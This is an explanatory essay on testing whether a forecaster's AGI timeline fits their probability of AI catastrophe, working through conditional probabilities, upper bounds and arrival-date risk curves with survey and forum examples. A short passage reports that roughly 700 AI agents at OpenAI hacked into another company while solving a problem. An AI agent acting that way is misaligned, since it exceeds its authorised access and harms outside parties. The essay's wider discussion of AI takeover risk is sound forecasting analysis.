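# Checking whether a forecaster's AI timelines fit their probability of AI catastrophe

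## What a timeline and a probability of catastrophe each claim

People who forecast the future of artificial intelligence often give two estimates. Their timeline is a date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the work people do, though forecasters set the exact threshold in different places. Their p(doom) is the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of control over humanity's future. The two estimates are about different things, but both come from the same person's beliefs about the world, so it is fair to ask whether one set of beliefs could support both.

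Suppose Ruth expects AGI within three years and puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%, while Martin expects AGI in forty years and puts the chance at 95%. Many listeners will find each pair of forecasts odd. Researchers have no agreed way of making sure that a system far more capable than its makers does what they want, and Ruth's timeline leaves at most three years for somebody to find one, for legislatures to act and for companies to change their habits. Her 1% sounds as if she has never considered the two questions together. Martin's pair seems odd for the opposite reason, because he gives researchers forty years and expects them to make almost no progress.

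Both reactions assume that longer timelines make catastrophe less likely. Many forecasters agree. The Forecasting Research Institute polls a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records on earlier forecasting questions. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. They may be right, but Ruth or Martin could have reasons to disagree.

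The numbers seem stranger in combination than they do one at a time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) puts the median on the forecasting site Metaculus at about 2033 and notes that some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives 2050, assuming AGI comes this century. On risk, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% among AI researchers surveyed by the research group AI Impacts in December 2024. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles of that survey as 1% and 25%, with answers running up to 100%. Ruth's 1% therefore matches the survey's lower quartile, and Martin's date is close to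 2065, the later quartile for the institute's experts. Martin's 95% is unusual by any of these measures.

### Credence and coherence

A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim, based on how sure they are that it is true. A forecaster can have a credence about AI catastrophe even though there are no past cases of civilisations building AGI from which to calculate a frequency.

A conditional probability is a credence in one claim on the supposition that another is true. To find it, throw out every possibility in which the supposition fails and ask what share of the remainder contains the event. For catastrophe C and the arrival of AGI A:

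P(C | A) = P(C and A) / P(A)

Here, "conditional risk" always means the probability of catastrophe given that AGI arrives. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% probability to AGI arriving by 2050, and a 10% probability to AGI arriving by 2050 and then causing a catastrophe. Their conditional risk for AGI that arrives by 2050 is 10/40, or 25%.

A set of credences is coherent if you can divide 100 points of probability among all possible futures in a way that matches every credence in the set. Someone who gives 30% to AGI by 2035 and 20% to AGI by 2045 has incoherent credences. Every future with AGI by 2035 also has AGI by 2045, so the probability for the later date must be at least 30%.

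Coherence is a weak requirement. It only concerns how a forecaster's numbers fit each other, so a forecaster can meet it and still be wildly wrong about the world.

### A timeline is a distribution

When Ruth says "within three years", she is probably leaving out much of her timeline. A full timeline is a probability distribution over arrival dates, including some probability that AGI never arrives. People usually quote only the median, the date by which they think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived.

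A median arrival year for AGI hides most of what matters for risk. Suppose two forecasters both give 2045. One thinks AI will improve steadily and that the remaining work is large but predictable, so she gives 2% to arrival within five years and 1% to no arrival this century. The other thinks present methods will either get there soon or stall for a very long time, so he gives 30% to each of those outcomes. He should be making emergency plans that she doesn't need, but he also gives much more weight to futures in which AGI can't hurt anyone this century because nobody has built it. A commenter on *Enough about AI timelines* complains that people plan far too much around a median year, and the same habit spoils comparisons between a timeline and a p(doom).

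Real forecasts show the problem too. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panelists will agree that AGI exists, and then for the year, supposing that this happens. The median expert gave 80% for the first question. For the second, the quartiles were 2039, 2050 and 2065. The familiar-looking "2050" is therefore a conditional median. Multiplying through by 80% gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with 20% left over for no agreed AGI this century, and the date at which the total reaches one half moves to the late 2050s. (These are medians across a panel, so the product is only a rough guide to what any one member believes.)

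The threshold for AGI changes the dates even more. The researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave 2042 as the even-odds date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Asked when every occupation could be automated, they gave 2098. Portfolio reports that the survey team does not know why the gap is so wide. The same respondents can therefore appear to have fairly short or very long timelines, depending on which question a reader quotes. The panel's experts were also given a demanding threshold, a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Sarma and colleagues point out that Metaculus sets a lower bar than many common definitions. This probably accounts for some of the difference between 2033 and 2050.

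A forecaster's date may also refer either to the day such a system first exists inside a company or to the later day when it has spread through the economy. Sarma and colleagues observe that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 can both be right. The earlier date is usually the relevant one for catastrophe, because a dangerous system could cause harm before it has any customers.

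Some timelines rest on an assumption that is easy to miss. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the forecasters behind a quantitative model of AI progress called the AI Futures Model, says that their dates now assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down, and acknowledges that they had been unclear about this before. Even on that assumption, one of the forecasters, Brendan Halstead, gives a 20% chance that an automated coder, a milestone well short of AGI, will arrive after January 2035.

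### What p(doom) leaves open

A p(doom) given without further detail is less clearly defined than a timeline given the same way, because it leaves open what counts as doom, the date by which it would happen, and whether the forecaster has assumed that AGI gets built.

A commenter on *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, says people conflate AI takeover, human extinction, extinction caused by takeover, and the loss of all value in the future. AI might take permanent control but keep humanity comfortable, which is an existential catastrophe on the definition above, though some people would hesitate to call it doom. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports panel forecasts of a different event, the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The panel's figure is not a p(doom), because humanity could recover from that event and a takeover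 that killed no one would not count.

The horizon is the date by which the catastrophe is supposed to have happened. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% was not an unreasonable estimate of the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade. That claim is properly specified because it gives both an event and a horizon. Many other claims are not properly specified. In *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024), Isaac King found people using the term for death within five to ten years, within 80 to 200 years, and shortly after AGI or shortly after superintelligence. He adds that one well-known podcaster seems to mean death at any time in the future.

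The panel's answers varied greatly with the horizon and the condition. Assuming rapid AI progress by 2030, the median expert gave the mass-death catastrophe a probability of 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. Assuming slow progress, the figures were 0.08%, 1% and 2%. An expert who held these medians could truthfully report a risk of 10% or of 0.08%, and a listener who heard only one of those figures would misjudge the expert's views.

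The most important condition is the arrival of AGI. One reader of King's essay suggested splitting p(doom) into the probability of AGI and the probability of doom given AGI, which makes it possible to compare p(doom) with a timeline. Other conditions are harder to see. A commenter on Hanania's essay suspects that some optimistic forecasts already assume governments will ban or curb the technology. If so, a low number reflects confidence in regulators, not necessarily a belief that the technology is safe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a poll at Harvard whose organisers took a question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers and added the qualifier "unimpeded". The audience's median answer fell in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among the researchers. The added word may explain some of the difference, but we can't tell how much, because the audience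 had chosen to attend an event on AI risk and more than two years had passed since the survey.

If Ruth's 1% covers only the period up to 2030, and she expects AGI in 2029, then it includes only the first year or so after AGI, which makes it a much milder claim than 1% for the whole century. Martin's 95% might be conditional on AGI, or it might be his overall probability of catastrophe by 2100, which would also require him to be nearly certain that AGI arrives by then.

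### What connects the two numbers

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. People expect the date of AGI to matter mainly because alignment research takes time, and a later date leaves more time for it. Laws and international agreements take time too.

The time after AGI arrives also matters. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that takes a decade, people can watch the early systems misbehave and correct them, so Ruth has more than three years to work with. If it takes a month, people will have little beyond what they worked out beforehand. Delay can also do harm. If AGI requires an idea nobody has had yet, computer chips may keep getting cheaper and more plentiful in the meantime, so that developers can scale the idea up as soon as someone has it. Forecasters call this accumulated computing power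 a hardware overhang.

The risk curve, r(t), combines these effects by giving the conditional risk if AGI arrives at date t. A forecaster's p(doom), so far as it concerns AGI, is the average of this curve weighted by their timeline. In 2022 the forecaster Eli Lifland, in *Forecasting thread*, asked readers how their estimate of AI risk varied with timelines. Many people had already answered the two questions separately, but Lifland said he knew of no earlier survey that had asked how the answers were related.

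A listener therefore learns mainly about the curve's height over the next few years from Ruth's pair, and about its height around the 2060s from Martin's. Probability theory doesn't require the curve to fall over time. It could be flat and low if alignment turns out to be easy, or flat and high if no amount of research helps, and it could even rise for a while if the overhang is large enough. A listener who finds both pairs suspicious is assuming a curve that starts high and falls, which puts Ruth's point far below it and Martin's far above.

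### Three verdicts

Some pairs of forecasts are contradictory because no probability distribution satisfies both numbers. The standard example is giving a higher probability to AGI causing a catastrophe by 2100 than to AGI arriving by 2100. Facts about AI can't resolve the contradiction, so the forecaster has to change a number or explain that one of them referred to something else.

Far more often, the pair is coherent only if the forecaster also holds a belief they have not stated. Ruth may think that today's training methods already produce systems that reliably do as their users intend, and that they will keep doing so as systems become more capable. Martin may think that alignment research has made no real progress so far and that forty more years of it would make none either. These beliefs can be checked against evidence by asking Ruth what she expects tests of the next generation of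 models to show, and Martin what result would have counted as progress.

Some pairs of forecasts are coherent without any added premise, once the terms are clear. In the discussion under *Stop talking about p(doom)*, a commenter describes people who think that current language models will not lead to AGI but that real AGI, when it comes, will be hard to align. They can give a low probability of doom before 2030 and a high one before 2100.

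The line between the last two verdicts is a matter of judgement. Any pair that isn't contradictory is coherent under some set of background beliefs, so we have to decide how unusual those beliefs must be before the forecaster should explain them. A commenter on *Against a General Factor of Doom* argues that answers to separate questions about AI often come from one underlying model, and that many combinations may not be coherent at all.

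The first step is to restate the timeline and the probability of catastrophe using the same AGI threshold, catastrophic event, time horizon and conditions, and to look for a contradiction. If there is none, the next step is to work out what risk the pair implies for each AGI arrival date. The third is to ask what the forecaster would have to believe about alignment research, governance, takeoff speed and hardware for the risk to follow that pattern across arrival dates, and to test those beliefs against the evidence. The last step is to check the result against surveys and the forecaster's own past revisions.

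## Putting the two numbers on the same terms

If Martin's forty years is a median, he gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2066. He can't also give a 95% chance to AGI causing a catastrophe by 2066, because that would require AGI to exist by then. Finding this contradiction takes no knowledge of AI. The same check works on any pair of forecasts, but only once the forecaster has said which events, dates and conditions the numbers refer to. People who skip that step find false contradictions and miss some real ones.

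### The upper bound

Let A mean that AGI arrives by some date, and C that AGI causes an existential catastrophe by the same date. Every future that contains C also contains A, so C can't be the more probable of the two:

P(C) ≤ P(A)

For the same reason "C and A" is simply C, which shortens the formula for conditional risk:

P(C | A) = P(C) / P(A)

If a forecaster gives 60% to AGI by 2060 and 15% to an AGI catastrophe by 2060, her numbers imply a 25% chance (15/60) of catastrophe by 2060 if AGI arrives by then. Any two of these three probabilities determine the third. If she has also said that this conditional risk is 50%, she has contradicted herself, because the chance of catastrophe would then be 30%, not 15%. Checking only that the chance of catastrophe is no higher than the chance of AGI would miss this contradiction.

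Ruth's forecast satisfies the bound. If she gives 50% to AGI within three years and 1% to catastrophe in the same period, her conditional risk is 2%, which may be foolish but isn't contradictory. A conditional risk of zero would also be coherent. The bound only rules out risks that are too high for a forecaster's timeline, so any argument that Ruth's is too low has to rely on evidence about AI.

### When weaker AI could cause the catastrophe

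The strict bound assumes that the catastrophe requires AGI. Some forecasters think a less capable system could be enough, for instance by helping someone make a weapon. Let C now mean an existential catastrophe from any AI by the date in question, and let q be the probability of one in a future where AGI has not arrived by then. The bound becomes:

P(C) ≤ P(A) + q × (1 − P(A))

With a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and q at 5%, the ceiling rises from 40% to 43%. If the forecaster's p(doom) by 2050 is 10%, weaker AI accounts for 3 points of it (5% of 60%), which leaves 7 points for AGI. Her implied conditional risk is then 7/40, or 17.5%, rather than the 25% she would get by dividing 10 by 40.

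The size of q depends on where the forecaster puts the AGI threshold. A system that outperforms most virologists and hackers but is a poor accountant would fail a test covering every office job, yet it could still be dangerous. AI agents have already done harm that nobody asked for. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that about 700 of them at OpenAI hacked into another company this summer while trying to solve a problem, though this was far from threatening humanity's survival.

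Surveys of AI risks rarely define catastrophe in a way that lets us use their estimates for q. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, and IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that they thought 18 of 24 kinds of risk were more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But their definition of catastrophe included $100 billion in losses, which a single bad hurricane can cause, and humanity would recover from most of the events they had in mind.

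### The panel's figures as one person's beliefs

To use a conditional median like the panel's in the bound, multiply by the probability of its condition:

P(AGI by t) = P(AGI by 2100) × P(AGI by t, given AGI by 2100)

The figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. If that were one person's number, that person would contradict themselves by putting the chance of AGI-caused doom by 2050 above 40%. The superforecasters' figures, 80% and 2047, reach 40% three years sooner.

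The table applies the experts' quartiles to two values of p(doom), each read with four different horizons.

| Horizon | P(AGI by then) | Conditional risk if p(doom) is 10% | Conditional risk if p(doom) is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 20% | 50% | contradiction |
| 2050 | 40% | 25% | 75% |
| 2065 | 60% | 17% | 50% |
| 2100 | 80% | 12.5% | 37.5% |

A person who says "30%" without a date could be contradicting themselves or could hold a fairly ordinary view for someone worried about AI.

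One reason not to apply these numbers to a real member of the panel is that the institute asked whether panelists would agree that a commercially available system qualifies as AGI. If AGI escapes from a laboratory and kills everyone before it is sold, no panelists will be alive to agree that it existed. An expert who fears this could put the probability of doom by 2050 above 40% without contradicting herself, because her probability of AGI is higher than her probability that the panel will agree it exists. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, previously objected to the way it reported a similar question. They said it presented a forecast of panelists' future answers as if it were the probability of the event, and the institute changed the text.

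The other reason is that panel medians are not one person's beliefs. Imagine a panel of three:

| Panelist | P(AGI by 2100) | P(AGI by 2050, given AGI by 2100) | P(AGI by 2050) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Second | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Third | 95% | 90% | 85.5% |

To test a particular person's forecasts, you need that person's own numbers. The medians of the two middle columns are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%, but nobody on the panel believes 40%, and the true median for 2050 is 25%. If the first panelist gave 30% to AGI-caused doom by 2050, a reader using the panel's 40% would judge her forecasts consistent, even though 30% contradicts her own 25%. The second and third panelists disagree so much that no single figure could represent both. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends plotting the range that covers the middle half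 of respondents' individual curves, which at least shows how far apart they are.

### Working backwards from a p(doom)

Sometimes a forecaster gives only the risk. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote in a 2026 forum comment that he put the probability of AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. He didn't give a probability of powerful AI over the same period, but the bound implies that it should be at least about 35%. By "powerful AI" I mean any system capable of taking over, whether or not it meets a definition of AGI.

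| P(powerful AI within ten years) | Implied risk of takeover, given powerful AI |
|---|---|
| 30% | contradiction |
| 35% | 100% |
| 50% | 70% |
| 70% | 50% |
| 90% | 39% |

If he gives powerful AI a 35% chance of arriving within the period, he would have to think that it always leads to takeover in that time, which is close to claiming that anyone who builds superintelligence dooms everyone. If he gives it a 90% chance, he would think that humanity will more likely than not still be in control after ten years of living with or preparing for such systems. His 35% chance of takeover is compatible with both of these very different views of alignment.

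### Mismatches that come from the wording

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists published estimates of p(doom) ranging from below 0.01%, for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Some of the spread is real disagreement, but many pairs of estimates that look incompatible are about different things.

The most common mix-up is between extinction and disempowerment. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times. He seems more worried about extinction than Shlegeris, whose 35% is a forecast of takeover. Shlegeris mostly agrees with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks about 25% of takeovers would end in literal extinction, which implies about a 9% chance of extinction (35% × 25%). Shlegeris's figure for extinction within the decade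 should be lower still, because Greenblatt's 25% includes extinctions that take up to 300 years.

The time horizon can change just as easily when a forecast is reported. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article refers to AI wiping out humanity "this decade", while the text below gives Hubinger's wording, "within the next decade". If a forecaster gives 20% to AGI by the end of 2030 and 60% by 2036, a p(doom) of 10% implies a conditional risk of 50% under the first wording and 17% under the second.

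The gap between "by 2100" and "ever" can be larger. If a forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2100 and a 90% chance of arriving eventually, and thinks it carries a 50% risk of causing catastrophe soon after it arrives, whenever that is, her p(doom) is 15% by 2100 and 45% with no time limit. Comparing the 45% with her 30% chance of AGI by 2100 would wrongly suggest that she contradicts herself. The time limit made much less difference to AI researchers' average answers in the 2023 survey. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives their mean estimate as 14.4% for extinction within 100 years, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a mean of 16.2% when the question had no time limit.

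A conditional p(doom) also looks too high beside an unconditional timeline. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the tournament's superforecasters later gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. A person who accepts that 13% and says "my p(doom) is 50%" seems to have broken the bound. But if the 50% is conditional on AGI by 2070, the unconditional figure is 6.5%, which is within the bound.

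A forecaster's p(doom) may be conditional on something other than AGI. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put extinction at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If he thought that condition had a 20% chance of holding, it would contribute 14 percentage points to his overall p(doom). To check the 70% against his timelines, we need his probability of AGI within three years under the same condition. If only AGI could cause the extinction, that probability must be at least 70%.

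Different thresholds for AGI can make one group of people appear to contradict itself. The 13% was for AI that could cheaply replace all human labour, or transform the world to a comparable degree. The superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance that by 2070 world output would rise 15% above its previous peak in a single year. Under another wording of AGI, their median was 20.5% by 2050, according to Rose Hadshar's write-up with the institute. The same event can't have a 20.5% chance of happening by 2050 and only a 13% chance by 2070. Someone who puts AGI-caused doom by 2070 at 15% is therefore above the probability of AGI itself under the first definition, but well below it under the other. When a commenter asked Shlegeris how long he expected the step from weak AGI to superintelligence to take on Metaculus's definitions, he declined to answer because he worried that his answer might depend on finicky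 details.

A forecaster who expects a long delay between AGI and catastrophe can look more optimistic than he is. Suppose he is sure AGI will arrive in 2040 and thinks it has a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe. He expects people to lose control gradually, so he puts only a fifth of that risk in the years up to 2050, which makes his p(doom) by 2050 10%. Dividing this by his 100% probability of AGI gives a conditional risk of 10%, which covers only the first ten years after AGI. Anyone checking his forecasts should ask him for the eventual risk separately.

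Medians that ignore the chance of AGI never coming have the opposite effect, and can hide a contradiction. If a forecaster says "2050" but means "2050, if it happens at all", and gives a 40% chance that it never happens, her probability of AGI by 2050 is 30%, half of the remaining 60%. If she also puts AGI-caused doom by 2050 at 35%, a listener who assumes she gives AGI a 50% chance by 2050 would calculate a conditional risk of 70%, and would miss that her probability of doom is higher than her probability of the AGI that would cause it.

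Other assumptions in a timeline need the same treatment. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which reports the 2023 survey, gives a 50% chance that machines will outperform people at every task by 2047, but only "if science continues undisrupted". Someone who shares that forecast and sees a 20% chance that war or a ban pushes the date past 2047 has an unconditional probability of 40%. An AI disaster before AGI would also disrupt science, so a forecaster who takes q seriously should lower their probability of AGI accordingly.

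### What to ask first

Before doing any further arithmetic, ask the forecaster:

1. What must a system be able to do to count as AGI, and does it count while it is still inside a laboratory?
2. Does your catastrophe have to kill everyone, or would a permanent loss of control be enough?
3. By what date would the catastrophe have happened?
4. Does your p(doom) assume that somebody builds AGI? Does it assume anything about regulation or a slowdown?
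5. Does your median date include the futures in which AGI never arrives, or in which a war or a ban holds it up? How likely are those?
6. Could AI that falls short of your AGI threshold cause the catastrophe, and how likely is that if AGI hasn't arrived?
7. How long after AGI would you expect the catastrophe to come?
8. On those definitions, what is your probability that AGI arrives by the date you gave for the catastrophe?

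## Working out the risk implied at each arrival date

Once a forecaster has answered those questions, she has still given a single p(doom) for futures as different as AGI next year and AGI in 2070. To find out what she believes about each of them, divide the future into periods and ask for two numbers per period: the chance that AGI first arrives in it (the weight, w) and the conditional risk if it does (r). Her p(doom) should then equal:

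p(doom) = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Each product is the probability that AGI arrives in that period and goes on to cause a catastrophe. AGI can first arrive in only one period, so adding the products doesn't double-count any risk. As the periods get shorter, the sum approaches the integral of w(t) × r(t), but forecasters' beliefs aren't that fine-grained, and four or five periods are usually enough.

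The weights, including a separate one for "never", have to add up to 100%. The risk to enter for "never" is q from the previous section, which is zero if only AGI could cause the catastrophe. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) did not count the AI systems of its day as a major source of existential risk because they lacked the general abilities to transform the world.

### Lifland's table

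Lifland answered his own question about risk and timelines when he posted it in September 2022. The last column multiplies his two numbers together.

| AGI arrives | Weight | Conditional risk | Contribution to p(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.65 points |
| 2025–2030 | 8% | 60% | 4.80 points |
| 2030–2040 | 28% | 55% | 15.40 points |
| 2040–2060 | 25% | 50% | 12.50 points |
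| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 17.10 points |
| Total | 100% | | 50.45 points |

Lifland started with an overall guess of about 50%, and he noted that the total agreed with it. This is a fairly weak check, because he knew what total to expect when he filled in the rows, but it would still have caught a large mistake. He described the whole exercise as exploratory.

In the table, AGI before 2030 accounts for only about 5 of the 50 points, though someone who heard his 50% in 2022 could easily have pictured a disaster in the next few years. The period with the lowest risk contributes the most points, because he thought AGI was most likely to arrive then.

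His curve falls by only 20 points in total. He thought alignment would turn out fairly easy in 10% of futures, where the date hardly matters. He expected extra time to help most in another 20%, where researchers would solve alignment mainly through hard technical work. In a further 20%, they would also need a lot of help from governance, and he wasn't sure whether later AGI would make that help more or less likely.

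The weights add up to 100% without a row for "never", so either Lifland was certain that AGI would arrive eventually or he included the futures without it in the last row, "after 2060". Suppose 10 of that row's 38 points belonged to futures in which nobody ever builds AGI. If the 45% is the risk given that AGI does arrive after 2060, as in the accompanying poll, the row should contribute 12.6 points (28% × 45%), and his p(doom) drops to about 46%. If he had already averaged the harmless futures into the 45%, the total is correct, but the risk from an AGI that does arrive after 2060 becomes 61% (17.1/28), so the risk rises in the last row instead of continuing to fall.

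The table is out of date. Its first period has ended without AGI, but deleting that row and scaling up the other weights changes the total very little, to 50.3%. Lifland's dates have changed much more. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, he gave 2035 as his median for AGI and about 2036 for superintelligence, whereas the weights in the table reach one half around 2050. Some of the difference could come from the definition of AGI. In the interview he meant AI that beats top human experts at basically all cognitive tasks, but when Roddy MacSween asked in the 2022 thread which definition applied, nobody answered. On risk, Lifland told AXRP that he was generally confused about the chance of alignment going well. Testing his 2035 median against his 50% risk estimate would be a mistake, because he gave them years apart.

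### Changing only the timeline

Suppose somebody keeps Lifland's 2022 curve but becomes convinced that AGI is close, and now gives 70% to 2025–2030, 20% to 2030–2040 and 10% to 2040–2060. The sum is:

(70% × 60%) + (20% × 55%) + (10% × 50%) = 42% + 11% + 5% = 58%

Her median has moved from about 2050 to about 2029, and her p(doom) has risen by less than 8 points. That small rise is correct, though a listener might think she hadn't accounted for her new timeline. A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest numbers in it, so with this curve p(doom) stays between 45% and 65% for any timeline on which AGI is sure to arrive.

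A steeper curve gives a different result. A month after Lifland's thread, his question became a forecasting question on Metaculus. In late 2025 the page for Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?* (2022) listed 50% for each of the first two periods, then 28%, 16% and 15%, apparently as the community's forecast. The last Metaculus period ends in 2099 where Lifland's is open-ended, but we can put the two curves through the same pair of timelines:

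| Curve | p(doom) with Lifland's 2022 weights | p(doom) with the short timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland's | 50% | 58% |
| Metaculus | 22% | 42% |

The same change of timeline nearly doubles p(doom) on the Metaculus curve. So when a forecaster changes her dates, we need to know how steep her curve is, as well as the dates themselves, to tell how much her p(doom) should have moved.

### One pair, many curves

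It would be convenient if we could work out the curve from the timeline and the p(doom), but we can't. Take a forecaster who gives 30% to AGI in the next ten years, 40% to the fifteen years after that and 30% to any later date, with a p(doom) of 30%. All of these curves fit:

| Curve | Next ten years (30%) | Following fifteen (40%) | Later (30%) | p(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
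| Falling | 55% | 30% | 5% | 30% |
| Rising | 10% | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| Humped | 10% | 60% | 10% | 30% |

Four people with these curves would give identical answers to the usual two questions but disagree about nearly all the implications. If they all learned that AGI would arrive in five years, the second person's p(doom) would rise to 55%, while the third's would fall to 10%. The second would probably welcome a long delay, while the third might consider it the worst possible outcome. The fourth may expect an arms race in the 2040s that later eases.

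The pair does limit the curve when p(doom) is close to 0% or 100%. If p is the total, the risk r in a period with weight w has to satisfy:

1 − (1 − p)/w ≤ r ≤ p/w

The right-hand side holds because one period can't contribute more than all of p(doom), and the left-hand side applies the same argument to the chance of survival. With p at 50% and a weight of 25%, the limits are −100% and 200%, so they don't restrict r at all. But if Martin's 95% is conditional on AGI arriving, and half his probability falls before 2066 and half after it, the risk must be at least 90% in each half. He therefore can't say that AGI is almost certain to end in catastrophe if it arrives in the next forty years but has a good chance of being safe if it arrives later. For Ruth's next three years, the upper limit is the 2% already worked out.

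### Asking for the curve

It is easiest to start by supposing that AGI arrived today, because the forecaster can look up which companies are ahead, who is in government and what safety methods exist. A LessWrong user once posed a version of this question about o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Suppose that this week OpenAI finds a cheap change that makes o1 as good as the company's median researcher, and that it can run a million copies at once. What is the chance of getting through the next decade without AI causing a billion deaths? The question is useful because it specifies the system, its owner and the deadline, but a billion deaths isn't an existential catastrophe, so the forecaster would need to change the outcome to match the one in her own estimate.

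One person thought doom almost certain, and another gave a 70–80% chance of avoiding it. When the questioner asked the second person how he expected the decade to go, he said that AI would need one to five years to automate AI research and another two to five to solve robotics. The questioner thought that even 100,000 extra researchers would produce superhuman AI fairly quickly, and that control would then become extremely difficult. Within a few messages they learned that they disagreed about takeoff speed, which they would not have discovered by comparing p(doom)s.

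After the question about the risk if AGI arrived today, the next step is to ask about arrival in five, fifteen and forty years, and what would be different at each date from the one before. "There was more time" isn't much of an answer until the forecaster says what people did with it. It also helps to ask what delayed AGI, for reasons Daniel Kokotajlo's example below should make clear.

The checker should ask for the weights only then, including one for "never", and leave the multiplication until the end, because a forecaster who can see the running total will be tempted to steer it towards the p(doom) she has already announced. If the total and the announced figure disagree, she should change whichever number she is least sure of, which may well be the p(doom).

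Working out the risk at each arrival date can expose contradictions that don't show in the original pair of estimates. Suppose Ruth says that AGI today would carry a 6% risk of catastrophe, and that the risk would average 4% over the next three years because safety methods are improving quickly. She sees a 50% chance that AGI arrives in those three years, so that period alone contributes 2 percentage points to her p(doom), twice the 1% she gave for the whole century. Her 1% passed the arithmetic test in the previous section, and it fails here only because she has now said how the risk depends on the arrival date.

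### Supposing AGI is late and believing it will be late

Kokotajlo, later the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, answered the poll attached to Lifland's thread. His conditional risks for the five periods were 95%, 90%, 75%, 50% and 50%. He wrote that the last two were higher than he had expected. He had often said that if Ajeya Cotra and Paul Christiano, two researchers who expected AGI later than he did, were right about timelines, humanity would probably be OK. He still thought so, and added that with Cotra's timelines his p(doom) would be below 50%.

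At first this looks like a mistake. The lowest point on his curve is 50%, so the average can't fall below 50% on any timeline where AGI is sure to arrive. Using somebody else's later dates with his curve therefore can't produce his answer.

Kokotajlo explained that supposing AGI arrives in 2042 isn't the same as supposing that Cotra is right. He had short timelines, so when he imagined AGI arriving twenty years later, only some of his probability went to worlds where Cotra's picture of AI was basically correct and AGI had simply been hard to build. The rest went to worlds he called "weird", where AGI would have come early if something hadn't stopped it. His example was a frightening AI accident in 2025, followed by a ban that holds for fifteen years, until North Korea builds AGI. He thought such worlds were more dangerous than Cotra's typical one, because by then AI would be cheaper to make,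 the hardware overhang would be larger and takeoff would be faster.

Suppose a forecaster gives 80% probability to a short-timelines model, on which AGI should come soon, and 20% to a long-timelines model, on which AGI is hard to build and progress is slow. If the short-timelines model is right, there is only a 5% chance that AGI arrives between 2040 and 2060, because it would take an accident and a ban to delay it that long. If the long-timelines model is right, the chance is 40%.

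| | Short model | Long model |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in the model | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of AGI in 2040–2060 on that model | 5% | 40% |
| Both together | 4% | 8% |
| Share of all arrivals in 2040–2060 | one third | two thirds |
| Risk if AGI arrives then | 80% | 35% |

Her conditional risk for 2040–2060 is one third of 80% plus two thirds of 35%, which comes to 50%. If she became convinced of the long model, her risk for the same years would be 35%. Both figures are correct, because the 50% assumes only the arrival date, while the 35% also assumes that the long model is right about how AI works.

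The more confident she is in short timelines, the more dangerous late arrival looks to her. If she puts 95% on the short model, about 70% of the arrivals in 2040–2060 come from weird worlds, and the conditional risk rises to 67%. Two people who agree on how dangerous each kind of world is can still report different risk curves because one has shorter timelines.

Kokotajlo also said he was fairly confident that risk would be very high if AGI came soon, but very unconfident about his figures for later dates. That seems right for anyone with short timelines, since those figures depend on scenarios they consider unlikely and have probably thought about least.

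It also limits what we can conclude from the 58% calculated earlier, because we changed the timeline but not the curve. People who change their timelines have usually learned something about AI, and that may change the curve too. The calculation shows that a small change in p(doom) can be coherent, but not what a particular person's p(doom) should be after she changes her timeline.

### What delay would cause

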